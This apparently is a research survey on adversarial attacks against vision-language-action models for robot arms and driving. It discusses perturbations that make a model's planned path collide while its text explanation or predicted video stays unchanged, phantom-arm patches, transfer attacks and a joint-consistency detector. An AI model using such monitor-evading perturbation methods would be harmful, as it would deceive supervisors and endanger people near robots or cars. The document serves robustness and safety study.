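A related study, *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), found that a simple classifier could identify the requested object almost perfectly from the internal features of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, although both models chose their targets unreliably. But the classifier used features of the instruction, which names the object, so its success doesn't show that the models had found the object in the image.

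### Planning a path into an obstacle

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, October 2026), a study of driving, provides better evidence about vision. The researchers tested Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of Alpamayo R1. They rendered each simulated scene twice, once with a stationary obstacle in the car's lane and once without it. The location, the car's motion and everything else in the images stayed the same, so any difference between the model's two plans must come from the obstacle.

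The model produced six paths for each scene. In 144 scenes with an obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead, 58.1 percent of the paths ran into it. At six new locations, 65.0 percent did. Yet a simple classifier could tell from the model's visual features whether an obstacle was present, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Some of these collisions were unavoidable because 8 metres didn't leave enough room to stop. At that distance, most paths braked almost to a stop but still reached the obstacle. Cercola and colleagues then gave the path generator the obstacle's exact position and steered it towards stopping in time, without changing the model's weights. The share of paths that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1 to 14.5 percent, and all the remaining collisions were at 8 metres. About three quarters of the original collisions were therefore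 avoidable, and the model could produce the braking paths needed to avoid them.

The planned distance seems to depend mostly on the car's current speed. On 120 recorded clips, removing the car's recent motion from the input changed the forward part of the plan roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Cercola and colleagues also found that, across 273 moments from real drives with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance had a correlation of 0.65 with the car's speed and 0.01 with the distance to the object. This second comparison is less convincing because most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, so the car didn't need to brake and a careful driver would also have ignored their distance.

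The model's explanations can also change without much effect on its planned path. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead from facing along the lane to standing across it, the share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 percent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. However, the path could not have become much shorter, since most paths at that range already ended nearly at a stop.

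Senna, a driving model that outputs decisions in words, chose to slow down or stop in 12 percent of cases, whether or not there was an obstacle ahead. When there was an obstacle, it often mentioned the stopped vehicle in its description of the scene.

The failure also occurred in closed loop, when Alpamayo 1.5 could replan as it drew closer. In reconstructions of real roads, Cercola and colleagues made the vehicle in front stop or, as a control, let it keep driving. In the 24 scenes where Alpamayo's car had to brake to avoid a collision, it hit the stopped vehicle 13 times. It never hit the vehicle that kept driving. When the vehicle in front stopped, Alpamayo's car slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with the control, which was too little.

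The evidence that the model detected the hazard is weaker in these closed-loop runs. The classifier trained on the first simulator did not work on the reconstructed roads. A retrained classifier was better at telling a vehicle from an empty road than at telling a stopped vehicle from a moving one. The model may therefore have detected a vehicle ahead but not that it had stopped, which would be a failure of perception.

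Cercola and colleagues also point out that a model's features can contain information the model doesn't use. Their experiments add something to the scene that should change the action, whereas a perturbation should leave the action unchanged. The experiments show that a model can fail to respond to a hazard that is present in its features, but not that a small image change can cause such a failure.

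### The same explanation and a different path

In *Say the Same, Act Differently* (November 2026), Feng, Zhang and colleagues looked for small image perturbations that change the path planned by the same driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, but leave its written explanation the same word for word. In one example, the model still writes that it will stop to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, while the planned path continues into that vehicle.

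The perturbations were limited to 0.05 on the model's own pixel scale, or about 6/255 if that scale runs from −1 to 1. The clean and perturbed runs used the same random seed. The table compares three kinds of perturbation. The share of identical explanations is based on 200 scenes, and the collision results are based on the 154 scenes in which the positions of other road users were known.

| What the perturbation was optimised to do | Identical explanation | New collision with identical explanation |
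|---|---|---|
| Change the path | 9.5% | 4.5% (7 scenes) |
| Change the path and keep the explanation | 83.0% | 48.7% (75 scenes) |
| The same, using directions in the model's features that barely affect the text | 89.5% | 52.6% (81 scenes) |

All three perturbations were about equally dangerous, with the perturbed paths colliding with something in 91, 94 and 95 scenes respectively. They differed in their effect on the explanation, which changed in nine scenes out of ten when the attacker made no effort to preserve it. The attacker therefore has to work to keep the explanation unchanged. However, a changed explanation may still sound reasonable, and a supervisor in a real car would have no explanation from the unaltered image to compare it with.

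Most of the difference between 52.6 and 4.5 percent, which Feng and colleagues emphasise, comes from having the optimiser preserve the text. Their more elaborate method added six scenes, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.45). It did preserve more explanations (179 out of 200, compared with 166), a statistically significant difference.

The study didn't test random image noise of the same size, so it doesn't show how often ordinary noise would change the path or the text. Random noise is unlikely to have as large an effect as these perturbations, though. When the model was given the original explanation, its path on the perturbed image was on average 53 metres away from the clean one, even with the method that best preserved the text. Over 6.4 seconds, that is like driving almost 60 kilometres per hour faster or slower than planned. A supervisor who looked at the path as well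 as the text would probably notice many of these extreme failures.

The collisions are also only predicted, since the car never drove the perturbed path. The other road users followed their recorded movements without reacting. In a version closer to a physical attack, Feng and colleagues placed a digital patch on the road ahead, with a size limit ten times as large. In up to 35.1 percent of scenes, the patch caused a new collision while the model's explanation stayed identical.

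Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern on a robot-arm model, InstructVLA. With the perturbation that best preserved the text, 85.0 percent of the model's responses stayed identical, while its actions shifted nearly as much as under an attack not designed to preserve the text. But that attack also left 72.5 percent of responses unchanged. The responses are short statements such as "I will move the cup to the sink", and the model could probably produce many of them from the user's instruction without relying much on the image. They didn't run the robot, so they didn't measure whether any tasks failed.

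### What an unchanged explanation can tell us

An explanation can stay the same because the model still interprets the scene correctly, or because the wording is too vague to reflect the change. Alpamayo 1.5's explanations are quite vague. It produced only 258 different ones across 1,181 recorded scenes. The most common, to keep distance from the vehicle ahead, appeared in 245 scenes, and the planned distance in those scenes ranged from 10 to 208 metres.

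The explanations contain some information about the path. Feng and colleagues gave only the explanations to a separate language model and asked whether the car would stop. The language model was right in 84.3 percent of scenes, whereas always answering "no" would have been right in 75.5 percent. But 36.9 percent of scenes had an explanation that also appeared in scenes with the opposite outcome. For example, stopping for a red light may be the correct explanation for a waiting car even if it drives off within the next six seconds.

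An identical explanation therefore suggests, at most, that the model still detected the vehicle ahead. The model could have misjudged how far away the vehicle was. Position errors can go unnoticed in explanations for the same reason they go unnoticed in labels and multiple-choice answers.

It is also unclear how much the explanations influence the path. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave driving models explanations that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene. The paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either the camera images or the car's recent motion, and the paper calls the explanations "functionally decorative". In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the explanations of four driving models while keeping the images fixed. To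 allow for sensitivity to wording, they compared each edit with a paraphrase that kept the meaning. Changing the meaning affected the path much less than blanking the cameras did.

*VLADriveBench* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5, finding that the model's explanations do influence its driving, while those of another model, ORION, don't. The paper also points out that a strong influence lets errors in the explanation affect the driving, while a weak one makes the explanation uninformative.

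If the explanation has little influence on the path, Feng and colleagues' result is less surprising, because one could easily change without the other. The two still tend to change together under ordinary sensor problems. In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that Alpamayo R1's path deviated 5.3 times more when its explanation changed than when it didn't.

### A normal-looking future and a wrong movement

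A world-action model's predicted video is a more detailed sign of scene understanding than a sentence, and a supervisor could inspect it before letting the robot move. Li and colleagues designed their BadWAM attack to test this idea. The attack searches for perturbations that change the action but keep the predicted video close to the one predicted from the clean image.

Two of the models tested predict a video of the future, so their predictions can be compared with their actions. An attack that tried to preserve the video lowered their success from 98.1 to 63.0 percent and from 98.4 to 67.0 percent. In both cases, success was only about eight points lower than under random noise of the same size. The paper's best-known result, a fall in success from 96.5 to 43.1 percent on LIBERO, doesn't test whether the action can change while the predicted video stays the same, because the model in that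 experiment doesn't produce a video when it runs.

The predicted videos didn't stay very close to the clean ones either. Their average distance from the clean prediction was 13.04, which is 7 percent less than the 14.01 for an attack that ignored the video. Li and colleagues don't give the distance under random noise, so we can't tell whether the predicted video was unusually close to the clean one for a perturbation of that size. They found that failed rollouts tended to have larger changes in action, whereas the changes in predicted video overlapped between successes and failures, which suggests that the video is a poor guide to whether the robot will fail.

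In *SteerTrace*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed a single perturbation of at most 4/255 for each world-action model and added it to every camera image in every task. They designed it to push the arm in a chosen direction while keeping the predicted future close to the clean one. They then measured how far the prediction moved, as a fraction of the clean prediction's size, and did the same for random noise with the same limit. RoboTwin is a second simulated benchmark, with 50 tasks for two-armed robots.

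| Model and benchmark | Change in prediction: noise | Change in prediction: attack | Success: noise | Success: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM-Joint, LIBERO | 0.65 | 0.53 | 88% | under 1% |
| Faster-WAM, LIBERO | 0.60 | 0.55 | 89% | under 1% |
| FastWAM-Joint, RoboTwin | 0.31 | 0.50 | 94% | 4.5% |
| Faster-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.30 | 0.56 | 90.5% | 0% |
| OpenWAM, mutual version, RoboTwin | 0.34 | 0.36 | 91.5% | 6% |

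The two LIBERO results are the strongest evidence that a world-action model's movements can go wrong while its predicted future looks fairly normal. Random noise changed the prediction more than the attack did, including when measured by LPIPS, a learned measure of image similarity. Yet the robot completed nearly nine out of ten tasks with the noise and almost none under the attack.

The result doesn't hold for every model or benchmark. On LIBERO, the attack changed the predictions of a third model, LingBot-VA, more than noise did (0.46 against 0.40). On RoboTwin, the attack changed predictions more than noise did for all six models Dai and colleagues compared. The mutual version of OpenWAM, in which the parts that predict video and actions have access to each other's features, came closest to the noise level.

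Part of the difference between the benchmarks comes from the noise. The attack changed FastWAM-Joint's prediction by about the same amount on both, 0.53 and 0.50, but noise changed it only half as much on RoboTwin as on the other benchmark. Dai and colleagues also gave one-tenth as much weight to preserving the predicted future on RoboTwin. A larger weight might have kept the predictions closer to normal, but it might also have weakened the attack.

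Dai and colleagues measured what the arm did by running FastWAM-Joint from 200 starting positions in LIBERO. After one action chunk, the gripper was on average 13.3 centimetres from where it would have been without the attack. The predicted video showed only 14 percent of the resulting change in the scene. When they changed only the random seed instead, it showed 54 percent of the resulting change. In 186 of the 200 cases, the prediction under attack looked more like the clean run than like what the robot then did.

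The part of FastWAM-Joint that computes the action reads features of both the current image and the predicted future. Replacing the perturbed features of the current image with clean ones removed 99 percent of the push in the attacker's direction, while doing the same for the predicted future removed only 12 percent. The perturbation therefore changed the action mostly without going through the prediction, which helps explain why the video could look normal. When the attack was not designed to preserve the video, more of its effect passed through the prediction.

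The attack's effect also depends on the method. Dai and colleagues found that BadWAM was about as weak as random noise at 4/255, half the perturbation size used in Li and colleagues' main tests. But BadWAM is a black-box attack, and Dai and colleagues' white-box perturbation shows that world-action models are still vulnerable at that size.

None of this establishes that the models still perceived the scene correctly. A change of 0.53 in the prediction is large, even if noise causes a larger one. Since the robot usually succeeded despite the changes caused by noise, the distance between two predictions is probably a poor measure of whether the model understands where things are. In LIBERO, where the layouts are predictable, a model might also produce a plausible video partly from memory. Conversely, *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) describes perturbations that corrupt the predicted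 future, and Dai and colleagues note that these barely change the model's action.

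## Are the model's internal visual features still intact when the action fails?

A slightly changed image may cause a wrong action in two ways. The vision encoder's features may still give the correct positions of the arm and objects, and the error may arise later, when the model turns those features into a movement. Or the features may be wrong about a detail that control needs but perception benchmarks don't measure, such as the gripper's position. A model with this second problem could name and locate a mug correctly and still move the gripper to the wrong place.

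The unchanged explanations and predicted videos described above are too coarse to show whether the model's internal visual features are intact. ADVLA's failures do involve damaged features, but only because the attack is designed to distort the encoder's features.

The clearest evidence for intact features comes from tests with moved objects. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* measured how much attention the words naming an object give to each part of the image. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0 to 30 percent, but the arm still mostly reached for the old position. In π0 and π0-FAST, the attention didn't follow the bottle at all, and both models had lost this ability before their LIBERO training. So for moved objects, π0.5 seems to fail mainly after perception, while the two older models also have weaker perception. However,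 moving an object changes the correct action, so these results don't show what a small perturbation does.

### A phantom arm

The best evidence for damaged features comes from a November 2026 study of adversarial patches. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, compared the encoder's features with and without a patch, tile by tile. They also measured how much each tile's features resembled those of a robot. For this they collected features from clean training images, some from tiles showing the wrist and gripper and some from the background. A tile's robot-likeness is

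R = D − D(robot)

where each D is the squared distance from the tile's features to the average of that group, scaled by how much the group normally varies. A high R means that the features fit the robot group better than the background.

One of the patches came from UADA, an attack whose objective is only to push the predicted action away from the correct one and doesn't involve the robot's appearance. The patch still produced strongly robot-like features at its own location, while features elsewhere barely changed. Wang and colleagues call this a phantom robot. Another attack, VLA-Hijack, weakens the robot-like features where the arm really is and disturbs features across the whole image.

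The damaged-features explanation fits the UADA patch well. The patch would hardly change the features of a mug elsewhere in the image, so the model could recognise the mug and still get the position of the robot's arm wrong.

To test whether a phantom arm can cause failures, Wang and colleagues pasted a picture of a second robot arm into the image. OpenVLA's average success on LIBERO fell from 68 to 4 percent, and π0's fell from 92 to 45 percent. π0 failed more than half the time even though it also receives the real arm's joint angles. A second arm is a large, visible change, but the result shows that misleading visual evidence about the robot's position can make these models fail.

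Wang and colleagues then optimised UADA patches with a penalty for changing the features of the tiles that show the real arm. As they increased the penalty, the patches changed those features less and did less harm, until they were about as harmful as a patch of random noise. They conclude that disturbing the robot's features contributes substantially to the attack.

This test is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any strong penalty leaves the optimiser less freedom to change the action, and the study didn't test a penalty that protects the target object or the background instead. The penalty also doesn't cover the patch's location, where the phantom arm appears. If the phantom arm alone caused the failures, an attacker could have kept it without incurring the penalty. Small changes to the features of the real arm may therefore matter as well.

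### Checking the image against the joints

A patch can't change the robot's joint sensors, and Wang and colleagues used this to build a detector. From the joint angles, the arm's known shape and the camera's calibrated position, they calculate which tiles should show the wrist and gripper. They then convert the robot-likeness scores into weights π that add up to 1 and compute the mismatch

D = √(Σ πₖdₖ²)

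where dₖ is the distance from tile k to the nearest tile that should show the robot. If all the weight is on the real arm, D is zero. If a patch ten tiles away takes a tenth of the weight, D is about 3.2 tiles.

The alarm threshold was set without using any attacks. The alarm flagged 97.8 percent of attacked frames for OpenVLA and 93.8 percent for π0, with false alarms on 1.7 and 0.9 percent of clean frames. After an alarm, the system blocks the encoder from using the tiles that contribute most to the mismatch, and it keeps blocking more tiles until D falls below the threshold or the system reaches a limit.

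The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four LIBERO suites, with 400 rollouts per condition. UPA-RFAS and EDPA are patch attacks that distort visual features. UADA requires actions as tokens, so it doesn't apply to π0.

| Image | OpenVLA, no defence | OpenVLA, defence | π0, no defence | π0, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68 | 68 | 92 | 92 |
| UADA patch | 0 | 64 | – | – |
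| VLA-Hijack patch | 2 | 62 | 21 | 89 |
| UPA-RFAS patch | 0 | 63 | 76 | 92 |
| EDPA patch | 0 | 62 | 82 | 92 |
| Picture of a second arm | 4 | 60 | 45 | 83 |

The defence also worked on a physical WidowX arm controlled by OpenVLA. The arm put a yellow duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with a patch, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence.

The recovery shows that the detector finds the patch, but it is weaker evidence about why the patch works, because blocking those tiles removes all of the patch's effects, including any unrelated to robot-like features.

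An attacker who knows about the detector can optimise a patch to keep the mismatch low. In tests on OpenVLA and LIBERO-Spatial, patches that avoided detection this way lost most of their effect. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their detector would miss a patch that disturbed the features of an object but left those of the robot unchanged.

### Which parts of the image matter to each model?

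A phantom arm can only do harm if the model uses the image to locate its arm. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this by covering parts of the camera image during LIBERO rollouts. They filled the covered regions with a background colour, except for the background itself, which they made black. The table shows how many percentage points each model's success rate fell.

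| Covered region | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target object | 76.5 | 47.8 | 60.3 |
| Gripper | 52.9 | 52.3 | 3.1 |
| Arm without gripper | 7.0 | 46.5 | 5.0 |
| Whole robot | 56.3 | 69.4 | 18.4 |
| Background | 25.3 | 30.0 | 27.1 |

OpenVLA failed almost every rollout when the robot was hidden. It receives only one camera image and the instruction, so it has no other way to locate the arm. This may be one reason patches that disturb robot features affect it so badly. OpenVLA-OFT can also receive joint readings, which would explain why hiding the gripper makes little difference.

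π0.5 lost 52.9 points when the gripper disappeared into the background but only 6.7 when the gripper was solid black. A black shape still shows where the gripper is, so π0.5 seems to need the gripper's position more than its appearance.

For π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, hiding the target did more harm than hiding the robot. If a perturbation damages these models' features, damage to the target's encoded position may matter more than damage to the arm's. However, the experiment shows only which information the models use, not which information a small perturbation damages.

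Shi and colleagues also blocked the direct route from image features to the action, and π0.5's average success fell from 96.9 to 1.0 percent. On LIBERO-Long, blocking this route only around the most vulnerable layer lowered success to 4 percent. An error in a few of π0.5's layers could therefore greatly reduce success even if the encoder's output were mostly correct. OpenVLA still completed 23.4 percent of rollouts with the direct route blocked in every layer, probably because some visual information also reaches its actions through the prompt's features.

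### Following a patch through the layers

Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, measured how far a patch's effect spreads inside OpenVLA. They optimised the patch on Prismatic-7B, the public vision-language model OpenVLA was built from, without using OpenVLA. The patch covers 5 percent of the image and is placed at a random position.

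Researchers passed clean and patched versions of the same frames through OpenVLA and compared the image features at several depths using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Similarity rose between the projector and the first layer of the language backbone, where the features of patched tiles mix with those of mostly clean ones, then fell through the deeper layers as the disturbance spread. At every depth measured, the optimised patch lowered similarity more than a random patch did.

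These features clearly aren't intact. But the attack was designed to make features dissimilar in Prismatic-7B, so finding the same effect in OpenVLA mainly shows that the attack transfers. Cosine similarity also combines everything the features represent, so it could fall because colours or textures have changed, even if the features still represent the positions of the gripper and the target correctly.

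The optimised patch changed the actions only about 12 percent more than the random patch did. Pang and colleagues converted the average distance d between clean and patched actions into a similarity score, e^(−d). The score was 0.48 for the optimised patch and 0.52 for the random one, which correspond to distances of about 0.73 and 0.65. Yet OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial was 39.0 percent with the optimised patch, 66.2 percent with the random one and 79.4 percent with no patch.

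Most of the measured action change is apparently harmless, since the random patch causes nearly as much change but lowers the success rate by only 13 points. As in the TRACO experiments, the average does not show which errors determine whether the task succeeds.

Pang and colleagues compared patches made on different source models. OpenVLA's average success was 49.0 percent with random patches, 43.8 percent with patches made on LLaVA-1.5, and 33.2 percent with patches made on Prismatic-7B. LLaVA-1.5 shares OpenVLA's language backbone but has a different vision encoder, while Prismatic-7B shares both, so much of the attack's effect seems to depend on the vision encoder.

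Patches made on PaliGemma, the model π0.5 was built from, barely affected π0.5. It completed 93.6 percent of rollouts with these patches and 94.6 percent with random ones. Pang and colleagues suggest that robot training changed the features too much for the attack to transfer, and that flow matching smooths out the remaining disturbance. They didn't measure π0.5's features layer by layer, so they can't tell how much each effect contributed. Flow matching alone isn't reliable protection, because TRACO redirected models that use it.

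### Lighting and camera angle

Misjudging the arm's position probably doesn't explain most failures under lighting changes. Wang and colleagues tested their detector, without retraining it, on lighting and background changes from *LIBERO-Plus*, and it could still locate the robot accurately from the features of OpenVLA and π0. Yet in Fei and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA completed only 4.4 percent of rollouts under lighting changes. The two studies used different runs, so the comparison is rough. Lighting changes may damage other features, such as those that encode the target's position, or the model may turn correct features into wrong movements.

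The mismatch score can also rise when the features are correct. When the camera was turned by 5 degrees, the score detected the change with an AUC of about 0.95 for both models. But the detector still used the camera's old position to calculate where the arm should appear, so the features could have located the arm correctly in the new image and still disagreed with that calculation.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, studied larger camera changes. They adjusted the features F that π0.5's encoder produces and left the rest of the model unchanged:

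F′ = (1 + γ)F + β

Here γ and β contain one number for each feature dimension, about 4,000 in all, and every tile gets the same adjustment. Training on one demonstration per task raised π0.5's success rate at new viewpoints from 48.5 to 87.1 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that the problem lies mainly in the visual features rather than the part of the model that produces actions.

The result also suggests that the features were somewhere between intact and damaged. Rescaling can't add information about where an object is in a particular image, so the original features must already have contained most of what the tasks required, but in a form that the later layers handled badly. We don't know whether small perturbations have the same effect, since a new viewpoint changes the image much more.

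*Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) found a similar link between features and failure when models ran with different robot hardware and cameras. For four models, larger shifts in the wrist camera's features came with larger drops in success. The shifts didn't reveal failures with a physical cause, such as a gripper that behaves differently but looks the same.

### Separating the two explanations

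Researchers could test the explanations directly by trying to read the positions of the gripper and the target from the model's features while a perturbation makes the action fail. They usually do this kind of test with a linear probe, a weighted sum of features trained to predict a known quantity. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that linear probes could read task-relevant information in every VLA design it tested.

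*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows how precisely a model's internal features can encode position when the images are clean. In MolmoBot, a VLA model for robot arms, probes explained 92 percent of the variation in the gripper's position and 75 percent of the variation in the target's. The probes used only features computed from the images and the instruction, without joint readings. When the gripper was within 15 cm of the target, their estimate of the distance between the two was off by about 1.3 cm.

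For the new experiment, researchers would train the probes on clean images and then leave them unchanged. They would choose a perturbation optimised only to change the action, since one designed to distort features would favour the damaged-features explanation. They would run the robot in a simulator, which gives the true positions at every step, and compare the probes' errors on clean images, perturbed images and images with random noise of the same size. A probe with an error of 1.3 cm cannot reliably detect a small shift in a single frame, but averaging over 100 independent frames would reduce the random part of the error to about 0.13 cm.

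The probes should cover the encoder's output and the later layers that influence the action. In OpenVLA, this includes the features of the prompt. The researchers also shouldn't give the probe the object's location. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* gives its probe a box around each object, which is reasonable for comparing encoders, but here it could hide a failure to locate the object.

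If the probes still gave the right positions in all these layers while the robot reached for the wrong place, the fault would probably lie in the step from features to action. If the probes placed the target 4 cm too far left and the gripper also went 4 cm too far left, damaged features would better explain the failure. If the old probes failed but new probes trained on other perturbed images worked, the features would still contain the information in a changed form, as they seem to after a change of viewpoint.

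A probe can read information that the model doesn't use, so the experiment also needs an intervention. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable method for models that answer questions about images. The researchers run a model on a degraded photo, replace selected image features with those from the clean photo, and check whether this restores the correct answer.

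Dai and colleagues restored the whole current image in FastWAM-Joint. Restoring only the tiles that contain the gripper, then only those that contain the target, would show which of the two the perturbation must damage to make the robot fail.

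## Why does a small image change grow into a failed task?

A small image change ruins a task only if it alters the model's action and the altered action puts the robot in a position from which it doesn't recover. How much a single prediction changes depends on how sensitive the model is to that particular image. Whether the robot then recovers depends on how it and the model respond to being slightly off course.

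### One prediction

For a very small perturbation δ, the change in the action is approximately

Δa ≈ Jδ

Here J is the Jacobian, a table of sensitivities. The entry in row i and column j is the change in action number i per unit change in pixel value j. For an arm with seven action numbers and one 224-by-224 colour image, J has seven rows and 150,528 columns. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the largest possible change in action number i is about

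ε · (|Jᵢ₁| + |Jᵢ₂| + |Jᵢ₃| + …)

An attacker gets close to this limit by matching the sign of every entry, while random changes mostly cancel out.

The Jacobian is also a product of two others:

J = J(action) · J(encoder)

J(encoder) describes how far a pixel change moves the visual features, and J(action) describes how far a change in the features moves the action. If a perturbation δ badly damages the features, J(encoder)δ is large. If the features barely change and the action still goes wrong, the later layers must be very sensitive to that small change.

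Recognition depends on the same pixels as action prediction, but it has a safety margin. Suppose a classifier gives the label "mug" a score of 9 and the next-best label a score of 5. A perturbation that narrows the gap from 4 to 3 leaves the label unchanged, but it may still shift the gripper's target far enough to make the grasp fail. A continuous action has no such margin inside the model, so any tolerance for error comes from the physical task.

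Models that output actions as tokens, such as OpenVLA, have a margin against small image changes, because their output changes only when another bin scores higher than the current top bin.

The formula holds only while the network responds almost linearly, and OpenVLA didn't in Tai's experiment. At the perturbation sizes researchers usually test, the Jacobian can suggest which images and directions are dangerous, but it can't predict how large the error will be.

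### Sensitive moments

A model's sensitivity also changes during a task. *Let It Be Simple* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured one kind of sensitivity in flow-matching models, which is how much a small change in the random starting noise changes the action when the images, instruction and joint readings are held fixed. The measure is the largest singular value of the noise-to-action Jacobian. A value of 0.5 means that a small change in the noise produces an action change at most half as large.

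The values for robot models were mostly below 1, while those for image generators were 100 to 1,000 times higher. In one rollout, the value rose above 1 shortly before the gripper opened or closed and dropped again right after. Near those moments, a small change to the noise made the gripper open or close up to two actions earlier or later within the chunk.

Chen and colleagues also found that, in 81 percent of 32 cases, the gripper command was most sensitive within two actions of the recorded switch. They chose these cases for their high sensitivity, so the figure isn't representative of typical moments.

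The peak probably occurs because the model is close to switching between two very different commands, keeping the gripper open and closing it. The image stayed the same throughout, so the peak doesn't show sensitivity to the image. A small image change could plausibly cause the same switch, but the experiment didn't test that.

The low values during the rest of the task don't imply robustness to image changes either. π0.5 completed about 98 percent of LIBERO rollouts whether it went from noise to action in ten steps or in one. This suggests that the noise has little influence because the images, instruction and joint readings almost fully determine the action. The comparison doesn't measure how the action would respond to a change in the images.

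### Memorised movements

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO tests models on the tasks they trained on, with the objects in almost the same places. A model can therefore score well by repeating movements from its training data. To test this, they changed the objects' appearance and positions, the instruction, the task and the background. In the examples they show, the arm followed nearly the same path when they moved, replaced or removed the target, or corrupted the instruction.

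The table gives average success rates in percent over the four LIBERO suites, with 50 rollouts per task. Of the two changes shown, only the new background is a perturbation.

| Model | Original tasks | New background | Moved objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 97 | 68 | 0 |
| π0 | 92 | 39 | under 1 |
| π0.5 | 97 | 53 | 21 |

The model listed as OpenVLA is probably OpenVLA-OFT, because its score on the original tasks is about 20 points higher than the score OpenVLA's developers published.

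The averages for new backgrounds hide large differences between tasks. π0 put the bowl on the stove in 98 percent of rollouts but never turned the stove on, which it had done every time with the original background. The model listed as OpenVLA completed 98 percent of rollouts on LIBERO-Goal and none on LIBERO-Object.

A model that chooses among a limited number of learned movements could behave like this. Most image changes would leave its choice unchanged, but one that altered it would send the arm along an entirely different path. This is an inference, because Zhou and colleagues measured task success and didn't identify which movement the model chose. A new background is also a much larger change than faint noise.

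*Not All Features Are Created Equal* looked for stored movements inside the models. The researchers recorded a model's internal activations during one task and wrote them into its action-generating layers while it ran in a different scene. π0.5 followed the recorded task's path in 99.6 percent of 1,968 episodes. The rate was 57.0 percent for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1 percent for SmolVLA.

A repeat of the experiment used π0.5 on a real UR10e arm, with the object moved 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position and closed its gripper on air or on whichever block was there.

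The paper concludes that the models bind movements to fixed positions in the workspace. The injection results are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the researchers overwrote layers 16 and 17 of π0.5's 18-layer action expert. By those layers, the network may have almost finished computing the movement, so it isn't surprising that it outputs the old one. Without the injected activations, the real arm followed the moved object, so the model did use the camera.

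π0.5's results on *LIBERO-PRO* also suggest only partial memorisation. With moved objects, it completed at least 88 percent of rollouts on four of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks and none on the other six.

To test how strongly π0.5's action features depend on seeing the target, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, covered the target with the image's average colour and measured how much the features changed relative to their original size. This relative change grew through the early and middle layers and shrank in the late ones. The late layers may depend more on a learned movement than on the visible object, but the relative change could also shrink because the features themselves get larger.

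Zhao and colleagues then carried information from earlier layers into the late ones, which raised average success by 4 percentage points across their main tests. But when objects had swapped places, π0.5's success rate fell from 9.2 to 7.2 percent.

### One millimetre per step

After a wrong action, the gripper is slightly out of place, and the model has to choose its next action from there. Let d(t) be the distance between the gripper and where it would have been at step t with clean images. A simple model of how this deviation develops is

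d(t + 1) = ρ · d(t) + e

where e is the new error at each step and ρ is the factor by which the existing deviation grows or shrinks. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use a fuller version of this equation. In their version, ρ becomes a matrix that combines the robot's own motion, its response to commands and the policy's reaction to being off course.

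When an arm receives its commands as relative movements, ρ depends on how the model responds to a deviation. If the model corrects a tenth of the deviation at each step, ρ is 0.9. If the model repeats a memorised sequence of movements regardless of the arm's position, ρ is 1. If the model steers slightly further away, ρ is above 1.

Starting from no deviation, the result after n steps is

d(n) = e · (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρⁿ⁻¹)

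The table shows the deviation after 100 steps with an error of 1 mm. For errors that go forwards or backwards at random, it gives the typical (root-mean-square) deviation.

| ρ | Same error at every step | Random direction at every step | Error at the first step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 mm | 2.3 mm | under 0.001 mm |
| 1 | 100 mm | 10 mm | 1 mm |
| 1.02 | 312 mm | 36 mm | 7 mm |

A steady error of 1 mm per step is quite large, because at 50 actions a second it amounts to 5 cm per second. With ρ = 0.9, the deviation levels off at e/(1 − ρ), or 10 mm, however long the task lasts, but with ρ = 1.02 it keeps growing until the arm hits something or the equation is no longer a reasonable description.

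A dirty lens or a patch on the table affects every frame and can push the arm in the same direction each time. A single bad frame adds its error once, and a robot that corrects itself soon recovers. Random noise that changes with every frame does less harm than a constant push, which fits what Guo and colleagues found when they added random and constant errors to π0's actions.

Over short stretches, ρ matters much less. After ten steps with a steady 1 mm error, the deviation is 6.5 mm for ρ = 0.9, 10 mm for ρ = 1 and 11 mm for ρ = 1.02. A gripper with 1 cm of clearance could miss in the last two cases, long before exponential growth adds much to the deviation.

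### When does feedback correct the error?

Feedback works only if the model can tell where the gripper and the target really are. Suppose a perturbation in every frame makes the model misjudge the gripper's position by 10 mm, and the model closes a tenth of the gap it perceives at each step. Then

d(t + 1) = d(t) − 0.1 · (d(t) − 10) = 0.9 · d(t) + 1

This is the table's ρ = 0.9 case with a steady error. The gripper settles 10 mm from where it should be, because at that point the model's estimate of the remaining gap is zero. If the model closed half the estimated gap at each step, the gripper would reach the same wrong position in fewer steps.

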